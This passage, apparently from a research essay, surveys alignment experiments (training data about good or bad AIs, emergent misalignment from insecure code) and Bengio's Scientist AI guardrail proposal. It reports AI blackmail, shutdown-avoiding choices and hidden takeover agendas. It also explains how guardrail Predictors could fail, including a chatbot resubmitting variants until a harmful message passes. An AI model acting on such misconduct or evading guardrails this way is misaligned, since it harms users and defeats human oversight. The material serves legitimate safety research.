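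Answers written under extra instructions differ from the model's usual answers in many sentences, so a much larger share of each transcript pushes the weights in the intended direction. On this account, the gain came from a stronger training signal.

Kutasov and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the reasons given for an action matter more than the action. In both sets the assistant declines, but in the more effective one it explains its values openly. The number of examples cannot account for the gain, because cutting the sets to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. (By reasons they mean the explanation that the user sees. They had switched off the model's private reasoning.)

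The advice data gave a similar result. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Omitting an earlier step, in which Claude improved the prompts, raised the rate only to 2 percent, a change within the margin of error.

Both comparisons change the stated reasons and the strength of the training signal together, because the rewritten answers are also further from what the model would have written. To separate these effects, researchers could rewrite the answers just as heavily for another quality, such as tact or clarity, without adding ethical explanation. If the stated reasons are what matters, those answers should do little better than the originals.

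Another result suggests that the training signal matters. Telling the model to stop at nothing in pursuit of its goals makes it misbehave more. But when the team put this instruction before highly aligned answers during training, misconduct afterward fell by more than it did without the instruction. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the instruction makes the good answers more surprising, so the model learns more from them.

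### Documents and stories about AI

If the model relies on its prior in situations the safety data don't cover, changing the prior should change its behavior in those situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on artificial documents about AI and then applied generic chat fine-tuning. A comparison model had the same fine-tuning without the documents.

Training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution significantly reduced misconduct, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail or the other dilemmas in mind. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories about characters who calmly handle criticism and difficult conversations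 reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the characters' psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but the trained models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn the details of a good character without fully adopting it.

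### Pretraining from scratch with different text about AI

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on their documents after it had finished pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and another on text filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved either well or badly.

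The team then posed 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with an aligned option and a misaligned one that would serve many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and had no matching documents. Finally, every model received the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

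| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad AIs added in a short final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
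| Good AIs added in a short final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The last column comes from tests in which the system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Although the models had identical post-training, their choices still depended heavily on the text about AI in their pretraining data. This supports the claim that the prior determines what the fine-tuning data do not, although the fine-tuning here was broad.

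Post-training included 150,000 conversations about safety, but it lowered the ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices only from 44.7 to 33.5 percent. When no system prompt described the assistant, the model that had read about good AIs throughout made slightly more misaligned choices after post-training (13.2 percent) than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety conversations, which mostly concern harmful requests and toxic language, and the test questions, which concern deception and the pursuit of power. Learning to refuse harmful requests apparently did little to improve behavior in other high-stakes situations.

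One row does not fit a simple account of the prior, which predicts that a model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining will end up worse than the ordinary model. After the same post-training, it was better, at 20.9 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to target. The model did end up worse when the documents were included only in the final stage. The finding that Marks and colleagues cite, that descriptions of malign AI lead to worse assistants, may therefore depend on when in training those descriptions appear.

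The well-behaved models also showed no broad change of character. Their scores for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness hardly changed, though they showed less Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they shared the two-option format and the general subject of AI safety with the questions that did. Each pretraining run was too expensive to repeat with other random seeds.

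Stories had far less effect in this study than the documents about high-stakes choices, whether the stories were classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion or tales of a virtuous entity with an unfamiliar name. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents resemble the test more closely, that stories spend many tokens on plot and scenery, and that their models may be too small to generalize from the stories to the test. Anthropic's models are more capable, which might explain why stories helped them, but nobody has tested this by varying model size while keeping the stories fixed.

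In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on one of its own models. OpenAI reports that training on Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AIs, between pretraining and post-training, made the model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, the model scored about the same whether it had trained on documents about good AIs or bad AIs.

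Data with no bearing on character do not change a Bayesian's prior about character. So either the reasoning training carried some evidence about character, or gradient descent erodes whatever it does not reinforce. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it reinforced what the documents had taught. This may be why the improvement survived.

### A better prior against narrow harmful data

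Tice and colleagues also tested whether training a model on text about good AIs protects it against emergent misalignment when developers later fine-tune it on narrowly harmful data, and they report that it did not. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the worked example with two authors, because it changes the prior and keeps the narrow data fixed.

The failure is less damaging to the Bayesian account than it looks. Documents about good AIs lower the initial weight of a bad assistant, but at the odds used earlier, 50 to 1 per example, four pieces of insecure code outweigh a prior of six million to one in favor of the old assistant. The remaining question is whether the author is bad at everything or only in one field, and stories in which AIs always behave well do not make the second kind of author more familiar. Protection would require a prior under which bad advice in one field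 is weak evidence about conduct in others, which documents about assistants with one isolated fault might supply.

### Why flawed advice spreads more easily

The assistant's starting character probably explains much of the asymmetry. An assistant that is already mostly well behaved assigns high probability to good examples, so training on them changes it little, while bad examples are less probable and force a larger change.

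If this is right, good conduct should spread readily from a bad or undecided starting point, and it seems to. Training on secure code quickly realigned a misaligned GPT-4o, though the earlier caution about response length applies. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the base model began near the middle, at 44.7 percent. The same amount of added text moved it to 0.9 percent in one direction and 73.5 percent in the other, so bad conduct did not inherently spread more easily than good. Both experiments had other aims, and nobody appears to have deliberately varied the starting character while using the same narrow set of good examples.

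Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of data diversity directly. They took reinforcement-learning exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but scores on the dilemmas improved faster, by a small but significant amount. Diversity cannot be a general requirement for broad generalization, though, since training on bad medical advice affects a model's behavior outside medicine even when the data covers only that subject.

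Models generalize from the files of flawed advice even though the files offer no justification for the flaws, so stated reasons are not required either. Reasons may matter more for good conduct because a good action has many possible motives. An assistant might decline to blackmail someone out of principle, out of caution, or because the idea did not occur to it, and each explanation predicts different behavior elsewhere. Subtly harmful advice to a trusting user has fewer innocent explanations. This is a plausible extension of author inference, but existing comparisons do not rule out that the difference comes from the strength of the training signal.

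The evidence is mixed on whether a ready persona fits the data. Pretraining text is full of decent people, so the obstacle cannot be a general shortage of good characters. But the text may contain few good AIs that act on their own under pressure, which is consistent with the effects of the AI's name and of the added stories. OpenAI's results suggest that supplying such characters in documents is not always enough.

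These factors vary together in the published work. The harmful datasets are narrow, give no reasons, and contain answers to which the model initially assigns low probability, while the good datasets come in many forms and mostly contain answers the model already rates as likely. A fair comparison would train the same model separately on two datasets about one subject, one with unusually conscientious advice and the other with subtly harmful advice, matched for length and for the probability the model initially assigns to the answers.

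## Scientist AI: a predictor trained toward a single posterior

A fine-tuned model behaves outside its training data according to a prior that nobody wrote down. Scientist AI is a plan to write the prior down and train a network toward the resulting posterior. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero, set out the plan with colleagues in 2025 and published a formal safety argument for it in July 2026. If the network matched the posterior exactly, the posterior would determine all of its answers. But real networks only approximate their targets, so the plan's safety also depends on which errors training tends to produce.

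### One probability for each query

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories and weights each by how short its description is and how well it explains the data. An inference machine, a neural network, answers queries by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

Bengio and colleagues chose averaging because ordinary training lets a learner rely entirely on one of several theories that fit equally well. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that an action will certainly cause harm while the other predicts no harm. The average puts the probability of harm at one half, whereas a network that relied only on the second theory would put it at zero.

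They also want each query to have exactly one valid probability, and they see queries conditioned on something impossible as the main threat to this. The posterior is undefined for such a query, so any answer satisfies the training objective, and a hidden goal-directed process in the network could choose which answer to give. Their remedy is to keep contradictory conditions out of queries.

One of the safety measures Bengio and colleagues propose makes this harder. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users would ask what would happen if the system's answer had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. If that scenario contradicts the training data, the answer is again undefined. They suggest running a second copy of the system to check whether releasing the first copy's answer could cause harm.

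Conditions that are merely very improbable cause a similar problem in practice. If the condition in a query has probability 10^-12, changing the answer from 0 to 1 changes the joint probability of condition and answer by only 10^-12, which would hardly affect training. The network's answer may therefore be almost arbitrary, even though the posterior is still unique.

The fine-tuning experiments left the model's answers open for a different reason. Asking a medically fine-tuned model for computer code assumes nothing impossible, so excluding contradictory queries would not have determined the model's answer.

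### An objective that reaches unobserved answers

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 whenever Q ≠ P_n

P_n is the posterior after a fixed set of n records, and Q is the network's answers to a large family of queries. The posterior is unique for a given prior. The training objective J must reach its optimum only when Q matches P_n on every query in the family, whereas empirical log loss scores only the recorded examples. The 2026 paper gives the conditions that J must meet but does not fully explain how to construct it.

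Many queries that matter for safety have no recorded answer. Nobody can directly observe what a person intends, or whether releasing an answer next year would cause harm. If J excluded such a query, two predictors could answer it differently and both bring J to zero, so the posterior would not be the only minimizer.

Training can still score an answer that isn't in the data by checking it against the network's other answers. If the earlier predictors A and B are hypotheses with equal weight, the rules of probability require the chance of a safe answer on a non-medical prompt to be their average, 0.795, even without an example of such a prompt. J could penalize a network that gave A and B equal weight but answered 0.95. But the rules alone do not fix the weights. If J had no term for the prior, a network could give A nine times the weight of B and consistently answer 0.951. J therefore has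 to enforce both consistency and the chosen prior.

To apply this to people's claims, the 2026 design adds an Explainer, a second model that proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. If the record shows that someone asserted a claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true. Suppose that half of all claims of some kind are true, and that people assert 80 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. An asserted claim is then true with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.889. Training can push the network toward this answer even if nobody ever learns which claims were true.

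This is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because developers can train on new queries without collecting answers to them. Bengio and colleagues write that it turns generalization into an optimization problem. However, a training run can evaluate only a small share of the queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. On nearly all valid queries, the network must generalize from the queries it was trained on, and its inductive bias affects how it does so. Developers therefore still face the coverage problem when they choose training queries, even though each query now has a well-defined correct answer.

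Some evidence suggests that networks can extend Bayesian answers in this way. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences of variables with a hidden common cause. The sequences came from three contexts that differed in one probability (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). Each model received no training signal at some positions in one context. Its predictions at those positions still had the right structure. The order of the variables did not matter, and once the cause was known, the variables that depended on it gave no further information about one another. One measure of dependence reached 0.56, compared with an exact average of 0.60.

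These models were trained on ordinary log loss, so the experiment does not test J. For each model, the researchers also kept the checkpoint closest to the exact Bayesian answers on validation data. Nobody could select a full-scale Scientist AI this way, because its exact posterior would be impossible to calculate.

### Ten bits of hidden agenda

A unique posterior could still be dangerous if it gave much weight to theories with a hidden agenda. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the prior makes such theories improbable. Under a description-length prior, ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. They expect an elaborate agenda to need many more bits. They add that planning a takeover would use computation the network needs for prediction, so the theory would also appear to fit the data less well.

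In the worked example with two authors, the same ten bits favored the author who was careless in everything, but a slightly better fit could outweigh them. If a theory with an agenda predicted each record better by 0.001 nats, about 69,300 records would cancel a hundred-bit penalty. A general predictor's training set would have far more records than that, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that an agenda worsens the fit.

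*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to doubt this claim. A consequentialist, here a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, has general problem-solving methods, which may predict better than a collection of special rules. One reader objected that developers usually fit a predictor to past observations and then extrapolate, which does not require an agent that tries to make its predictions come true. Neither side measured how much consequentialism would improve or worsen prediction.

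A theory of human writing has to include some agendas to predict well, because some people lie and scheme. Bengio and colleagues want to keep agents in the world model, and in the 2026 paper they argue that a posterior can describe a malicious agent without becoming one. Suppose a theory with weight 1/1,025 predicts that releasing some answer will certainly cause a disaster, while all other theories put the chance at one in a million. The weighted average is about one in a thousand, enough for a cautious system to withhold the answer. A learner that kept only its most probable theory would put the chance at one in a million and miss the danger.

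The prior over theories does not directly govern the network's weights, so the network could have its own agenda and depart from the posterior wherever that served the agenda. The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses this case.

### The bound for imperfect predictors

The theorem assumes a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, ordinary program code queries the Predictor (the trained network) for the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If release raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work and a 30 percent chance that revealing that estimate would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

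Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, so a hazard does not count if they fail to reflect it.

They sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups whose values of J fall in the same narrow interval. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

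probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Averaged over the bands, the dangerous share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, which proves the result. Suppose the dangerous share before training is one in a million in a low-loss band and one in 10,000 in a high-loss band, and that training multiplies each share by at most 10. The bound is then 10 × 10^-4, or one in a thousand. If C_bad were 10,000, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1.

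The theorem is therefore only as informative as the estimates of its two factors, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariance, which means that no training signal depends on the effects of deploying the Predictor's answers. Without such a signal, training does not directly select for Predictors that cause harm.

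This removes one important route to hidden goals, but the fine-tuning experiments show that others remain. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code also used a fixed file and no reward for consequences, yet it made models broadly misaligned, including models without assistant training. Those models had learned from human text, and their loss did not penalize misconduct outside the file, whereas J should. Still, the experiments show that training can greatly increase a rare kind of behavior without any signal about its effects.

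Mingard and colleagues found that training small networks resembles sampling from a posterior, which is some evidence that C_bad is small. But even a million trained copies cannot show what happens to solutions with a probability far below one in a million.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the 2026 paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users severely, the chatbot might need 100 harmful turns with each, and the guardrail would have to let all 10,000 through. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

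Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the result can be very different.

| What has to go wrong | Share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent errors, each with probability 0.01 | 10^-20,000 |
| One fault per user that affects all 100 turns, each with probability 0.01 | 10^-200 |
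| One shared fault with probability 10^-6 that affects every judgment | At least about 10^-6 |

In the last row, a single hidden factor shifts all 10,000 judgments. Predictors with this factor make every error, so the probability of all 10,000 errors occurring together is at least the probability of the factor. The factor would also be hard to notice in ordinary error rates. If each error still had a total probability of 0.01, any two would occur together only about 1 percent more often than if they were independent.

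A shared fault can arise without a hidden agenda. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so an error that adds the same amount to both log-odds cancels out. But if a network underestimated how much conversation can affect a person, it would underestimate the difference between the two log-odds on every turn, with every user.

Random networks may also be biased toward such faults. Mingard and colleagues found that networks are inherently biased toward simple functions. If that bias resembled a description-length prior, a pattern of errors that took 20 bits to specify would have a probability of about one in a million. A pattern with a probability of 10^-20,000 would take about 66,000 bits. A rule such as "underestimate the effects of conversation" probably takes much closer to 20 bits.

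In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which the Predictors in a band are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. They show that it is extremely rare for a Predictor's deviation from the posterior to be concentrated in the dimensions that matter for the harm. If the sphere has a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm, those 10,000 account for 1 percent of a Predictor's squared deviation on average. The chance that they account for at least 5 percent is below e^-20,000.

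They concede that this rarity can disappear if the deviations that matter for harm line up with flat, high-volume directions. The Predictor can change a lot along these directions while its loss stays nearly the same, so much of the band lies there. A shared factor could create such a direction. The persona subspace in Qwen suggests this, since one small set of directions affected advice in several fields.

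The best defense of the Scientist AI proposal is that a broad error should raise the loss. A Predictor that underestimated every harm would disagree with the posterior on many queries, which would put it in a higher band, and training would tend to correct it. In fine-tuning on bad advice, broad misconduct did not raise the loss because the loss ignored other subjects. The defense therefore depends on J's coverage. If J covers all subjects, a broad fault is easier to detect than a narrow one, which also takes more bits to specify.

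### How the safeguards affect the argument

Requiring J to give substantial weight to queries about harm directly increases their coverage, but the effect on an error depends on how many of those queries have it. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 5 percent but the Predictor gives 1 percent, a KL divergence of 0.041 nats. If queries about harm have 1 percent of the total weight and the Predictor makes this error on all of them, J rises by about 0.0004 nats. If it makes the error on only one such query in a thousand, J rises by about 0.0000004 nats, and training could easily fail to correct it.

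Developers can raise the weight, but they also have to find the right queries. Bengio and colleagues require the safety set to include every query whose answer could change the probability of the harm. Nobody could list all of these in advance, and the 2026 paper reports no experiment on how much weight or variety would be enough.

Consistency constraints apply even to answers that were never observed, and they limit approximation error. A Predictor that labeled each step of a harmful plan safe would also have to give compatible answers about paraphrases, consequences and causes. But these constraints cannot detect a wrong prior, since a Predictor that matched the posterior for a different prior would be perfectly consistent. Methods for approximating such posteriors have worked on a small scale, but Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had tried them only on specialized theories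 with short descriptions.

Contextualization, the step that sorts the training data, changes what the Predictor learns from human text. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a record of who said what, when and where. For example, the data might include a true record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, even though the claim itself is false.

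This should make training on bad advice less likely to change how a model itself behaves. The Predictor would treat a file of insecure code as evidence about the programmer who wrote it, and could correctly expect careless medical advice from the same person, but its training would not reward it for writing like that person. So contextualization changes the data and the hypotheses that compete to explain them, while requiring the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true adds coverage.

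The hard part is determining what "true" means where nobody has verified the facts. In the earlier example, people asserted 80 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. A network that swapped the labels "true" and "false" would predict the same assertions, but it would give an asserted claim a probability of 0.111 instead of 0.889. Verified facts on related subjects can favor the correct labeling, and so can a prior under which people are usually right. Even with both, the network could still confuse what is true with what experts would endorse, which is a subtler error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem. They propose tests with paraphrases, translations and matched pairs of factual and reported statements, but have not published results.

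Starting from random weights instead of a pretrained language model changes the inductive bias. The Predictor would not inherit an assistant's character or a set of personas ready to enact, but it would still have to represent human characters to explain human text. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would contain enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions. Its safety therefore depends on keeping its knowledge of harmful people separate from its own answers, and nobody has shown that a large network trained this way would keep them separate.

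This safeguard is also the most expensive. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale model would need billions. The 2025 plan therefore begins by fine-tuning an existing model into a guardrail, which would keep the inductive bias that the full design is meant to avoid. This guardrail could provide useful evidence about the objective and the data format, but less about training from scratch.

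Abstention limits the damage from uncertainty and approximation error, but it does not add coverage or change the prior. It works when the Predictor's estimates reflect its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues prove that cases of unjustified confidence, such as giving a probability above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, become rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries people will actually ask, which is much of what needs to be shown. The result also allows confident errors on rare queries. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a shared fault can affect both the answer and the check.

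Withholding answers also makes the system less useful, because a guardrail that reacts to every improbable theory of disaster would block many harmless answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the formal argument, denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that may be true only of the Predictor's training. The announcement also describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

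### Tests and criticism

Bengio and colleagues describe how an experiment could refute their estimate of R_shell. Researchers would train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that the estimate was too low, though a search that found none would not show it was right. The low-loss groups matter most, but networks with random weights almost never fall into them, so the paper suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics.

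A smaller experiment could test the assumption about coordinated errors. In an artificial world like the one used for the small transformers, researchers can calculate the exact posterior. They could train thousands of networks toward it, designate some outcomes as harmful, and measure how often a network underestimates all of them together. If this happened much more often than it would if the errors were independent, the comparison with 10^-20,000 would fail even in a favorable setting.

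Other criticism concerns what people would do with an accurate Predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks how to cure cancer. The best answer might include building an AI agent to do the research, and building one would bring back the risks Scientist AI was meant to avoid. A guardrail could withhold the answer if the designers had listed this kind of harm. But the theorem covers only goals that arise within the Predictor, not deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of it.

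LawZero does intend to build such agents. Bengio told Wiblin that the Predictor can be used to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and that actions can be chosen using those estimates. He expects similar guarantees to hold for a Predictor trained in a modified way. But choosing the action with the best predicted result favors actions whose risks the Predictor has underestimated. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned of this effect in world models trained by maximum likelihood, where optimization finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Averaging over theories should reduce the problem, but an approximate average still has errors, and a search for the best action can still find them.

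In the chatbot example, search matters a lot even if the guardrail's errors are independent, with a probability of 0.01 each. Suppose the chatbot can try 1,000 versions of each harmful message until one passes. The chance that the guardrail blocks all 1,000 is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so the chatbot gets a harmful message through on all 10,000 turns about 65 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside their theorem, but LawZero's first planned use is a guardrail around untrusted agents, which would have to withstand such queries.
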